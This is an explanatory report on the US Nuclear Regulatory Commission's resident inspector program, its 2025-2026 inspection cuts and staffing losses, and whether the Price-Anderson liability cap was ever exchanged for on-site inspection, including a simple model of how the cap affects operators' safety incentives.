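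In 1979, residents usually worked from 8 a.m. to 4:30 p.m., when plants did most maintenance and testing. Five such shifts cover about a quarter of a week. The GAO calculated that constant coverage would take five or six inspectors per plant and considered it unnecessary unless their duties grew. Inspectors also make some visits at night and on weekends, and they respond to unexpected events. In one early case, a company called its resident at home after a reactor shut down late at night. The inspector returned to the plant and could soon tell headquarters that there was no serious problem.

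Residents do much of the baseline inspection, the minimum that every operating reactor receives. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, the present framework for baseline inspection dates from 2000 and covers reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards against theft and sabotage. Specialists from the regional offices examine subjects such as welding and radiation protection, because no resident can be an expert in everything. The NRC has recently reduced inspection hours, but Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the agency kept the framework and still plans for at least two residents at every operating reactor.

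A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, guarantees inspectors an office and access to the plant. On request, the company must provide a private, rent-free office convenient to the plant for the NRC's exclusive use, with heat, light and cleaning (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The rule suggests 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment.

The company must also give residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", according to the text on FindLaw. Inspectors still have to identify themselves and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. The NRC added the comparison with employees after commenters on the draft rule asked for it. Visiting inspectors had sometimes taken up to 30 minutes to get in, enough time for managers to learn they had arrived. Some also had to wait for an escort. The NRC's special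 review group found that delays were most common while a reactor was shut down for refueling and maintenance, when direct observation probably mattered most.

Companies soon accepted the arrangement. In interviews with an NRC contractor, they said residents did not disrupt operations and made technical problems easier to discuss. They also thought having inspectors on site might make the public more willing to accept nuclear power, but they would not say that the inspectors improved safety.

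### From a finding to a penalty or a shutdown

Suppose a resident inspector is watching a test of an emergency diesel generator, which would power safety equipment if the plant lost its outside electricity. The generator fails to start because of a maintenance error. The inspector makes sure the operators know and tells the regional office. The license limits how long the reactor may run without the generator. If the repair takes longer than that, the company must shut the reactor down without waiting for an order.

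The inspector and a supervisor in the regional office then consider whether the company should have prevented the fault and whether it is more than minor. The company must correct even a minor violation, but the NRC does not normally publish a finding about it. For a more serious fault at a reactor, the NRC estimates how much it increased the chance of core damage over a year. Residents can do the initial screening, and risk analysts handle the cases that need a detailed calculation.

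For example, the generator might have been out of order for 36 days, or about a tenth of a year. If the chance of core damage was running 5 in 100,000 per year above normal during that time, the increase for the year is one tenth of that, or 5 in a million. Under the system introduced in 2000, this would be a white finding:

| Rating | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response to a single finding |
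|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | The company corrects the problem and baseline inspection continues |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | An extensive inspection of how the company runs the plant |

Most findings are green, the lowest category of safety significance. After one inspection at Three Mile Island, the NRC treated a violation of very low safety significance as "non-cited", partly because the company had already put it on its own list of problems to correct. The company had 30 days to contest the decision. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* reports that changes adopted in 2026 will reduce the number of green findings. NRC staff say the changes do not remove the duty to correct violations.

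If a finding appears worse than green, a panel of regional and headquarters officials reviews the proposed rating. The company can respond in writing or at a meeting before the regional office issues the final rating. The NRC then uses a published table to set the level of extra inspection, based on the rating and any other recent problems at the plant. At the table's most serious level, the NRC does not allow the reactor to operate.

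A high risk rating does not usually lead to a fine. The NRC mainly fines companies for deliberate violations, violations that cause actual harm, and conduct that obstructs its work, such as submitting false information. The regional office and the Office of Enforcement at headquarters handle these cases together. Only senior NRC officials or the commissioners can order a shutdown, and the company can ask for a hearing.

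Severe sanctions are rare compared with violations. In fiscal 1979, the NRC conducted more than 6,000 inspections, including visits to users of radioactive materials, and found at least one violation in about a third of them. It imposed nine fines and issued three orders to stop or change operations or suspend a license. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC took 71 "escalated" (more serious) enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025, two fewer than in 2024. These totals cover the whole agency and do not show how many cases began with a resident inspector.

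A resident inspector can question operators, report what the operators are doing and recommend that the NRC act, but the company's staff continue to run the reactor. When the GAO asked in 1979 what a resident should do on seeing a safety valve open when it should be closed during an accident, some NRC officials said the resident should only observe, while others said the resident should at least tell the operators. Everyone the GAO asked agreed that a resident should never take over the controls, because the operators had far better training. The NRC now expects residents to tell operators promptly about important safety problems.

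### Keeping inspectors independent

Early in the resident inspector program, a House committee warned in its report on the NRC's 1979 budget that some loss of objectivity was a natural result of daily contact with plant employees. The GAO wrote that an inspector who got to know most of the staff by first name might come to feel part of the plant and take outside criticism of it personally.

Under the NRC's early code of conduct, resident inspectors had to be careful about whom their families socialized with, which clubs their wives joined and even whom their children chose as best friends. In a small town, plant employees might be the only neighbors with similar interests. The NRC still discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and residents must disclose any earlier relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. Ethics rules also bar inspectors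 from owning stock in the companies they regulate, and federal law bars them from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with.

Limits on the length of a posting are meant to prevent close ties, but they also remove people who know the plant well. The NRC (1980) told the Senate about three-year postings, and by 1983 the maximum had risen to five years. The GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) found that a resident needed one to two years to learn a plant fully, which is one-third to two-thirds of a three-year posting. The GAO agreed that moving inspectors helped their objectivity, but warned that experienced inspectors might resign to avoid another move.

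The limit later rose to seven years, and in September 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memorandum recording the decision, gives continued difficulty in filling the posts as the reason. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) also argued that moving every seven years made the jobs hard to fill. Neither document cites evidence about how long inspectors can stay at a plant before their judgment suffers. Under the new limit, learning the plant would take 10 to 20 percent of a full posting. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) applied the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on staying objective.

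Two inspectors at a plant can check each other's judgment, which Greher and colleagues considered the best protection against lost objectivity. Residents also answer to supervisors in the regional office, whom they called almost daily in the program's early years. Their findings appear in public reports every quarter, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. The NRC also created a national team to review inspectors' work, including their objectivity, but after about two years the team had reviewed management at only five sites, none with a resident inspector.

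### Training, staffing and fees

Early resident inspectors often started work with little training on the plant they would inspect. Their reactor simulator course lasted seven days, while trainee reactor operators normally spent two to three months on a simulator. Inspectors assigned to pressurized water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, trained only on a Westinghouse simulator, even if another company had designed their plant. Greher and colleagues estimated that most new inspectors would need 18 to 24 months of preparation before becoming a site's senior resident. The rapid expansion also took experienced people away from the regional offices.

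Candidates must now pass an examination before a board of at least three people, and they take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, 79 percent of residents said their continuing training was adequate, but only 52 percent said they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. Some older problems also remained. Office assistants could work only ten hours a week, so residents still did some of the clerical work that the GAO had complained about in 1979. Dave Lochbaum, who taught at the NRC's training center before writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, recalled that after a new graduate did well in training on boiling water reactors, the NRC sent the graduate to a plant with a pressurized water reactor.

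In late 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. The agency offers them special salaries, plus payments for relocating and staying in the job. When the commissioners extended the posting limit in 2025, they also opened the jobs to people with degrees in the physical sciences and allowed up to three years of full-time remote work at the end of a posting.

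Licensees help pay for the inspectors at their plants through fees to the NRC. The agency's fee rule for fiscal 2026 is designed to recover nearly all its costs, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guidance for Nuclear Plants Seeking Longer Lives*. But licensees cannot choose the inspectors or cut their pay, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and the NRC hires the inspectors and pays their salaries.

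## Was the liability cap ever traded for inspection?

In 1957 Congress capped reactor owners' liability so that they would build reactors, not in return for accepting inspectors. Owners already needed federal licenses, and the NRC did not station inspectors at their plants until two decades later. The 1957 law also added some safety procedures, but the AEC made those concessions, not the companies. Congress and the NRC have since changed liability and inspection at different times and for different reasons. In 2024 Congress extended the liability system by 40 years, and in 2026 the NRC cut more than a third of its routine inspection hours.

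### What Congress wanted in 1957

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957), the original Price-Anderson Act, gives two reasons for limiting liability: "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". Brown describes the first aim as guaranteeing money for victims. Neither aim required closer supervision of running reactors.

The AEC did not want more supervision either. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, describes an agency trying to protect public health without rules that would hold back the industry. In February 1955 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told the commissioners that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". He thought most of the Joint Committee felt the same way.

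Francis McCune of General Electric brought the liability problem to Congress in 1954. He admitted that it was awkward to ask for government help when the industry wanted less government control. Congress could have asked for more control in exchange, but lawmakers and officials instead argued about how much the government should promise, whether it should act as an insurer, and what it should charge. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

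The companies paid for the government's promise in money. The AEC had planned to charge each licensee only $100 a year for paperwork, but the Bureau of the Budget, the White House budget office, objected that free cover would be a subsidy. Congress set a fee of $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce, with lower rates possible for some reactors. At the full rate, a 500-megawatt reactor would have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. Private insurers planned to charge $250,000 a year for their much smaller layer of cover at the Dresden plant in Illinois.

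In 1956, some members of Congress tried to trade the liability cap for public reactors, but they did not ask for inspectors. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build several reactors of its own because they thought private companies were moving too slowly. Their bill, named after Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, passed the Senate in July. In the House, the Democratic leader John McCormack warned that defeating it could delay the liability bill, Price-Anderson, which mattered to "the big fellows". The House sent the Gore-Holifield bill back to committee by 203 votes to 191, and the Democratic leadership then let the session end without a vote on Price-Anderson.

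Holifield was also the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent from the Price-Anderson bill, in both 1956 and 1957. He believed it would let companies take undue risks with public safety, and he wanted the first reactors built on isolated government sites under government supervision. This proposal was closer to on-site oversight than anything else Congress discussed, but Holifield wanted it as an alternative to the cap. In 1957 he proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from licensing any reactor that its outside safety experts had reported against. The House overwhelmingly rejected the amendment and passed the bill on a voice vote, after struggling to keep a quorum.

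### The concession the AEC made

The 1957 law's three safety provisions came out of the dispute over the Detroit Edison reactor. The AEC had approved that project in 1956 despite the doubts of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Senator Anderson then pressed the agency to publish the committee's reports and to hold a public hearing on every reactor.

The AEC resisted both ideas. Mazuzan recounts that Commissioner Willard Libby feared losing good experts if their individual opinions became public. William Mitchell, the agency's general counsel, warned that a legal duty to hold hearings would be hard to repeal even if it later proved useless. In December 1956 the commissioners adopted a milder procedure. They would publish a notice and a staff analysis of each application, and hold a hearing if someone asked for one.

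Anderson was not satisfied, and the AEC badly wanted his bill. He persuaded the Joint Committee to add his safety provisions to it. Sections 5 to 7 of the Act gave the expert committee a permanent legal basis, required it to report publicly on every power reactor application, and required the AEC to hold a hearing on each application. The commissioners disliked these provisions but accepted them to get the liability law.

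Congress did strike a bargain, but with the regulator rather than the companies, which had little to lose from it. McCune wrote in support of Anderson's proposals, and representatives of two insurance pools also backed them. Insurers had their own reasons for wanting strict licensing. In 1955, a group of insurance executives who had studied the AEC's records told the agency that reactors would be insurable only with an expert safety committee and "stringent safety standards" for licenses.

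The labor federation AFL-CIO was fighting the Detroit reactor, and Benjamin Sigal, an attorney for the federation, told the Joint Committee that Congress should not pass the liability bill without the provisions on the safety committee. Even this demand concerned what happened before a reactor received its license. The Act required the AEC to investigate the causes of any accident likely to need government money, but Congress set no minimum for inspecting a plant that was running normally.

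### How the license and the cap are connected

The strongest evidence for a connection is in section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1957. Every reactor license must require the company to maintain insurance or other financial protection and to sign an indemnity agreement with the regulator. A company therefore has to join the liability system to run a commercial reactor, and has to accept federal regulation to get the cap for that reactor.

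The U.S. Congress also allowed the AEC to make applicants give up any legal immunity from claims. The broader waiver of legal defenses followed in 1966. Brown explains that Congress wanted victims to have similar rights in every state but met strong resistance to replacing state law with a federal right to sue. As a compromise, it made companies waive their defenses. Like the insurance requirement, the waiver helped victims collect money but did not give inspectors access to plants.

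Congress kept discussing the two subjects together for some years. In April 1962 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held two days of hearings, published as *Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1962). Shared hearings are weak evidence of a bargain, though, because the Joint Committee handled nearly all atomic energy business.

The cap and the inspectors also cover somewhat different sets of companies. The Energy Department's contractors receive Price-Anderson protection through their contracts, without needing a reactor license. The NRC also posts resident inspectors to nuclear fuel facilities, but the 1957 Act left the insurance and indemnity conditions for licenses to hold nuclear materials to the regulator's discretion.

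The clearest trade in the Act's history involved those contractors. In the mid-1980s the Energy Department and its contractors faced severe criticism over safety and environmental problems at aging nuclear sites. Some lawmakers wanted the government to be able to recover from a contractor whatever it had paid to that contractor's victims, so that contractors would bear the cost of accidents themselves. In 1988 Congress gave the department the power to fine contractors for safety violations and strengthened the criminal penalties. Brown describes these penalties as a compromise, adopted in place of a right to recover payments.

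In a single 1988 law, Congress let the contractors keep their protection from large claims, and they accepted stronger enforcement in return. In 2005 the House tried again to let the government recover its money, this time in cases of intentional misconduct, but the final law left the proposal out. The 1988 trade shows that Congress can exchange protection from liability for tougher safety enforcement. However, the trade did not apply to licensed power reactors, and the contractors accepted penalties instead of resident inspectors.

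### Three readings of the history

Nuclear companies did not accept resident inspectors in exchange for the liability cap. When the cap became law in 1957, nobody was proposing to station inspectors at commercial plants. The NRC later justified the resident inspector program by citing more time on site, better knowledge of each plant and public confidence. It did not present the inspectors as something companies owed in return for the cap.

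A weaker reading is that Congress reached one settlement with the industry over time, which included both the cap and safety regulation. The evidence on licensing fits this reading well. The insurers wanted strict licensing, Anderson attached his safety provisions to the liability bill, and section 170 makes financial protection a condition of the license. It is hard to imagine Congress capping liability for reactors that no federal agency had reviewed.

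Congress and the NRC seem more likely to have adopted the liability cap and resident inspection as two separate policies that happen to cover many of the same firms than as a package. Events between 2002 and 2005 support this view. Congress twice let the authority to bring new reactors under the Price-Anderson Act expire, first for about six months and then for about nineteen. Existing plants kept their coverage because it lasts as long as the license, so their owners had no expired promise to complain about, and the NRC kept its inspectors there.

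The same rule limits what Congress can demand when it renews the Act. A company with an operating reactor keeps its existing cap even without renewal, so threatening to let the law expire gives Congress little influence over that company's conduct. Someone proposing to offer AI developers a cap in return for accepting inspectors can cite the nuclear license as a model for attaching conditions, but not the nuclear industry as proof that companies once accepted that exchange.

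### Longer liability cover, fewer inspection hours

Recent changes show how separate liability and inspection policy now are. In 2024 Congress extended the liability system to the end of 2065 without making the extension depend on any level of inspection. The ADVANCE Act, which was meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, became law in July of that year. According to Morgan Lewis, section 507 of the act required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspection programs. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the agency to revise reactor oversight "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

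In 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks in each procedure. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved a much larger revision. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38 percent, including the 2025 changes and planned cuts to security inspection.

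In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's executive director, King (2026), put the existing requirement at 2,012 inspection hours a year for a site with two pressurized water reactors. A 38 percent cut would leave about 1,250. The nominal figure was about 2,165 hours per site when the program began in 2000, so the NRC had removed roughly 150 hours in 25 years and was now removing about 765.

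The commissioners cut engineering inspections more than their staff had proposed. The staff wanted to reduce them from 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners approved the 175-hour inspection but ordered it only once every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. The staff had also proposed ending a separate team inspection of how companies find and correct their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two inspectors instead of four and a visit every three years instead of every two. The staff had calculated the 38 percent before the commissioners made these changes to its proposals.

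On April 3 the commissioners approved the security changes. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors will use about half the resources they previously did. They will focus on watching a plant's most important security operations instead of checking a long list of separate requirements. The 38 percent figure already includes these savings, so the two cuts cannot be added together.

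The NRC based its case mainly on the industry's record since 2000. King reported three trends:

- Accident precursors, meaning events or equipment faults that could have led toward core damage, fell by about 60 percent.
- Reactor scrams, or rapid shutdowns, have averaged about half as many a year since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight rise near the end of the period.
- Findings rated worse than green have averaged about 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014, partly because the NRC changed how it rated security problems.

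These are substantial improvements, but they happened while inspectors were spending around 2,000 hours a year on each site, so they do not show that plants would have improved as much with 1,250. The NRC has a better argument for cutting particular inspections that took many hours and found very little.

The NRC publicly cited the industry's performance, better technology, the ADVANCE Act and the President's order as its reasons for removing more than a third of the inspection hours. It did not cite liability, and the cap stayed at about $16.3 billion. If the companies had accepted inspection in exchange for the cap, removing those hours would have raised the question of what they should give up or pay instead.

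Advanced reactors may separate the two policies further. King noted that the NRC has yet to decide whether they need resident inspectors. Their owners could therefore receive liability protection under the extended Act without ever having a resident inspector.

### Objections and a smaller workforce

Before the votes, Nilsen reported objections from inside and outside the NRC in a CNN story, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*. The story described an internal proposal to cut inspections for emergency preparedness by 56 percent, security by 48 percent, radiation protection by 38 percent and reactor safety by 30 percent.

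Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the trend with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, when regulators let the plant's owner inspect itself. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the President's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Both objected to more than the number of inspection hours. An agency under political pressure might inspect often and still avoid unwelcome conclusions.

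An NRC employee who spoke anonymously said that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the companies missed, and that with fewer hours they would miss more. The employee also expected more colleagues to leave, but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to a reduction in itself but said the agency would have to check whether it had made the right one.

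At least one NRC staff member formally disagreed with the plan's new test for deciding which problems are serious enough to document. The agency did not publish the objection. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of reactor regulation, defended the cuts in a video to staff, arguing that security, radiation and emergency inspections produced few findings because companies now managed those areas well.

In their March decision memo, the commissioners told the staff to assess the combined effect of this and other regulatory changes, and allowed them to adjust the program again if safety performance declined significantly. That protection depends on the remaining inspections and plant data revealing a decline in time, and on having enough trained people to add the hours back.

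Staffing may be the harder problem. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on September 28, 2026, found that the NRC had lost a net 500 or so staff between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had given the agency new powers to hire directly, set more flexible pay and award bonuses. By July 2026 the NRC had used only the bonus power, paying $335,000 to 18 people.

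NRC officials told the GAO that they first needed to finish a reorganization and work out which skills they were short of. The planning tool for that work had fallen behind schedule several times, and the NRC expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2026. The GAO also found that the agency had no measures of whether the new powers helped it hire or keep staff.

The GAO's total covers the whole agency, not just inspectors, but an NRC letter about the reorganization lists six senior resident inspectors from one region among employees on leave before a deferred resignation. The agency said it expected no layoffs and would rely on people leaving or moving to other jobs. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the agency also planned a new office for licensing advanced reactors. The commissioners want regional inspectors to learn licensing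 work as the agency moves resources from oversight to licensing. Experienced inspectors who stay at the NRC may therefore spend less time inspecting.

### What the law would have needed to include

The Atomic Energy Act already sets a minimum that the NRC cannot lower on its own. Section 170D requires mock attacks on nuclear plants "not less often than every 3 years", and the commissioners had to keep that interval when they halved the security inspection effort. But the requirement leaves the NRC room to change who runs the exercises. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC plans to watch exercises run by the companies instead of supplying the equipment and the mock attackers itself.

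Baseline inspection has no comparable minimum number of hours. The NRC's rules guarantee resident inspectors an office and access to the plant, but the agency sets inspection hours in program guidance, which has become easier to change. Morgan Lewis reports that the commissioners have let the staff make future revisions to the oversight process, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a particular change is a matter of policy. The staff may announce a revision in a note to the commissioners' assistants, and the NRC does not always publish those notes.

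To tie the cap to inspection, Congress would have had to add a condition to section 170 alongside the insurance requirement. For example, the cap could apply to a reactor only while the NRC kept two resident inspectors at the site and had completed at least 2,000 hours of inspection there in the previous year. Under that rule, the NRC could not have made its 2026 cuts without asking Congress to change the law or exposing companies to unlimited liability, so the companies would have had a strong reason to defend the inspection budget.

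Under such a rule, a company could unfairly lose its cap because the government had failed to hire enough inspectors. A fairer version would remove the cap only if the company obstructed inspectors. If the NRC fell below the minimum number of inspectors, it would have to stop licensing new reactors until it caught up. Politicians who wanted more reactors would then need to pay for inspectors first.

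A fixed number of hours could also become outdated, much as Mitchell feared compulsory hearings would. Inspectors might fill the time with routine checks of little value. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the NRC lower the minimum through a public vote, with written reasons and a delay long enough for lawmakers to object. Whatever its form, the condition would have needed to be in place before the first licenses were issued, because each reactor keeps its liability cover for as long as its license lasts.

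## Does the cap make operators less careful?

The case for tying the liability cap to inspection is strongest if the cap gives operators less reason to be careful. In theory it does, because a company has little financial reason to prevent damage it will not have to pay for. But bankruptcy would limit what most operators paid even without a cap, and a serious accident costs the plant's owner a great deal apart from liability. Economists' estimates of what the cap is worth to the industry differ more than a hundredfold, and there is almost no direct evidence about the cap's effect on safety.

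### A simple model of precaution

Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on safety, and the yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. A company that cares only about money chooses the x that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × L, where L = min(H, A, C)

The loss the company will bear, L, is the smallest of three amounts: the harm to the public (H), the company's assets (A) and the most the law makes it pay (C). The company keeps adding precautions until one more dollar of safety spending reduces its own expected loss by only a dollar. Society would want it to continue until one more dollar reduces the expected harm to the public by only a dollar. The company therefore stops too early whenever L is less than H.

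Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* counts being judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages) as one cause, because a company cannot lose more than it has. It uses the term "charity hazard" for the similar effect of expecting a government bailout.

If an accident would do $100 billion of damage to the public, a safety measure that cuts its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 is worth $50 million a year to society. A company with $10 billion in assets and no liability cap would save only $5 million a year in expected losses, because it would go bankrupt before it had paid everyone. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of one reactor owes at most about $166 million in retrospective premiums, so the measure saves the owner about $83,000 a year. The possibility of bankruptcy removes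 90 percent of the incentive, and the cap removes almost all of the rest.

Suppose each further halving of the risk costs the company another $2 million a year. The company will pay for a halving only if it saves the company more than $2 million a year. The last row adds $5 billion for the owner's own losses, such as the ruined plant.

| Whose loss counts | Size of loss | Value of first halving, per year | Halvings worth buying | Resulting yearly chance |
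|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | $100 billion | $50 million | 5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Uncapped company's | $10 billion | $5 million | 2 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Capped company's, premiums only | $0.17 billion | $83,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Capped company's, with its own losses | $5.17 billion | $2.6 million | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |

These probabilities make the arithmetic easy but are too high for a real reactor. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) cites an NRC estimate of about 1 in 3,300 per year for a core meltdown, and most meltdowns would do far less than $100 billion of damage. If the chance of the $100 billion accident were one in a million per year, halving it would be worth $50,000 a year to society, $5,000 to the uncapped company and $83 in premiums, which are the same proportions as before.

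The $10 billion in assets is also an assumption, and owners have some control over it. A parent company can put each reactor in a separate limited liability company that owns little else. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power: Still Not Viable without Subsidies* cites a 2004 GAO finding that such stand-alone companies owned nearly 30 percent of US reactors. The GAO was not worried, because the insurers require parent companies to guarantee the retrospective premiums, but that guarantee covers only the premiums. If Congress abolished the cap and did nothing else, a reactor company worth $1 billion would still have only $1 billion to lose, and halving the risk would save it $500,000 a year.

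### What the owner loses anyway

The lower court in *Duke Power* found that the cap "tends to encourage irresponsibility" among the builders and owners of nuclear plants. The Supreme Court rejected this finding in 1978. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the cap did not change the licensing process, and that an accident might hurt the utility financially more than anyone else, perhaps bankrupting it.

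The accident at Three Mile Island a year later supported the second point. The cleanup cost far more than the liability payments, and the owner, General Public Utilities, had other losses too. According to Dubin and Rothwell, it arranged $412 million of credit in June 1979 to buy replacement electricity. Regulators in Pennsylvania and New Jersey did not let it raise rates to cover the cost of that electricity until May 1980, and never let it charge customers for the interest on the credit. They also stopped it from earning a return on the plant, and allowed earnings on the undamaged Unit 1 again only when it restarted in October 1985.

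Including these losses makes the cap look less harmful. In the last row of the table, the capped company could lose $5.17 billion, about half the uncapped company's $10 billion. The uncapped figure does not rise, because the company cannot lose its plant and then pay victims with the same money. If an accident wiped out the company's whole value, the cap would make no difference to its incentives.

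However, owners insure much of this loss. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that one utility, Constellation Energy, had about $6.5 billion of insurance for its own property and lost output, more than 14 times what one of its reactors had to provide for damage to the public. Almost half of that insurance covered only certain terrorist attacks, so the ratio for an ordinary accident was closer to 7. Even so, if insurers paid $3.3 billion of the $5 billion in the example, the first halving would save the company about $0.9 million a year and would no longer be worth buying. This assumes that insurers charge risky plants the same as safe ones, but to some extent they charge risky plants more.

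Customers may also bear part of the cost. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that state regulators would let a utility recover 80 percent of what it spent on replacement electricity, which would reduce its yearly cost from $510 million to about $100 million. The more a utility can recover from customers, the less it has to gain from avoiding an accident. A company that sells power in a competitive market cannot count on recovering this cost, so it has more to lose from an accident.

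The bigger problem is that an owner's losses give it a reason to prevent a meltdown but not to limit the damage outside the plant. Suppose a meltdown has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and a stronger containment building would cut the public's losses from $100 billion to $20 billion without saving the reactor. The building would be worth $80 million a year to society. It would be worth nothing to the capped company, which would owe the full premium either way. The uncapped company with $10 billion would gain nothing either, because even the smaller accident would bankrupt it.

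The cap also weakens the incentive to choose safer sites and designs. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, told the Senate in *Renewal of the Price Anderson Act* (2002) that the cap was "less a subsidy of nuclear power than of nuclear catastrophe". He argued that under the cap, a remote reactor, or one whose design could never do more damage than the cap, has no advantage over a reactor that could devastate a city. He is right about the cap, but abolishing it would reward safer sites only if reactor owners could pay for damage above the capped amount.

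The cap could also affect what a company does during an accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that once damage passes the cap, making the accident worse adds nothing to the operator's liability. Under the American system, well before damage reaches the cap, the owner of one reactor pays only about one cent of each extra dollar above the primary layer, and the owners of the other 94 pay the rest. But people trying to stop a meltdown also want to save their own lives and the plant, so this is probably the least important of the cap's effects.

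### The same bill for every reactor

The operator at fault owes the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other operator. If each of the 95 reactors in the scheme had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up the premiums, an owner could expect to pay about $15.8 million a year per reactor. Only $166,000 of that would come from the risk at its own reactor, and the rest would depend on how carefully other companies ran theirs.

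This gives the other owners a strong shared interest in each plant's safety. Halving the risk at one reactor saves its owner $83,000 a year in expected premiums and saves the owners of the other 94 about $7.8 million. Together they gain more than the uncapped company with $10 billion would from halving its own risk. So the retrospective premium mostly shifts the incentive for care from the operator to its peers, rather than destroying it.

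The peers may not be able to act on that incentive individually, because each has only $83,000 a year at stake per reactor and would prefer that the others paid for any policing. They need an organization that can inspect plants and put pressure on bad operators. A company with many reactors has more reason to act alone. In 2009 Exelon was the sole owner of twelve, and at today's premiums it would save about $1 million a year from halving the risk at any one plant. But concentrated ownership also makes it more likely that one company's financial trouble would leave many premiums unpaid.

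Dubin and Rothwell tested whether larger premiums would make utilities install safety equipment sooner. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new safety systems, including computer displays of important plant data and better emergency procedures, but set no common deadline. They modeled each utility as choosing the most profitable installation date. They assumed that the equipment cost $17 million at first, that half of this cost fell by 10 percent a year, and that installing it cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent. A utility that waited therefore saved money but ran the higher risk for longer.

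They then varied the maximum premium and the discount an owner would get for installing the equipment. The table gives the number of years an average plant would wait.

| Maximum premium per reactor | No discount | 10% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (the law in 1987) | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.64 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 2.88 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 2.35 | 0.54 |

Raising the premium twenty-one-fold without a discount brought installation forward by less than five months. Adding a 30 percent discount to the larger premium brought it forward by almost three more years. The new equipment reduced an owner's chance of causing an accident by only 3 in 100,000 a year, which was worth about $3,000 a year at a premium of $105 million. The discount had a larger effect because it applied after an accident at any plant. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident at one of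 them was about 3 percent a year, so a discount of $31.5 million was worth roughly $945,000 a year.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, especially that utilities calculate so precisely. Two other writers had argued that engineers and financial analysts could not make such fine calculations about safety. Dubin and Rothwell replied that executives could act as if they had made them, even if they could not explain their reasons. The ranking of the two policies is more believable than the exact dates because $3,000 and $945,000 are so far apart.

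Congress considered charging safer plants less. A 1985 Senate bill would have let the NRC set lower premiums according to a plant's size, location and other hazards. Two House bills in the same Congress would have let other utilities recover their payments from the operator of the damaged reactor. None of the three bills became law. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million and kept it equal for all large reactors. In the model, a similar increase without a discount brings installation forward by less than three months.

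Premiums for the primary insurance already varied with risk. In 1987 a reactor's average premium was about $800,000 a year, and insurers could lower it by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent depending on safety performance. The worst plants could therefore pay up to $400,000 a year more than the best, even though this insurance covered only the first $160 million of damage.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

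Economists usually measure the value of the cap as the extra premium an operator would pay to insure itself against all damage to the public. This value matters for safety as well as for energy costs, because the cap can discourage many worthwhile precautions only if the uncovered damage is large on average.

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) assumed that the existing premium for the first $160 million of cover reflected the real chance of smaller accidents, and took the chance of a worst-case accident from the NRC. They fitted a curve to both to estimate the chance of every size of accident, then added up the expected damage above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments.

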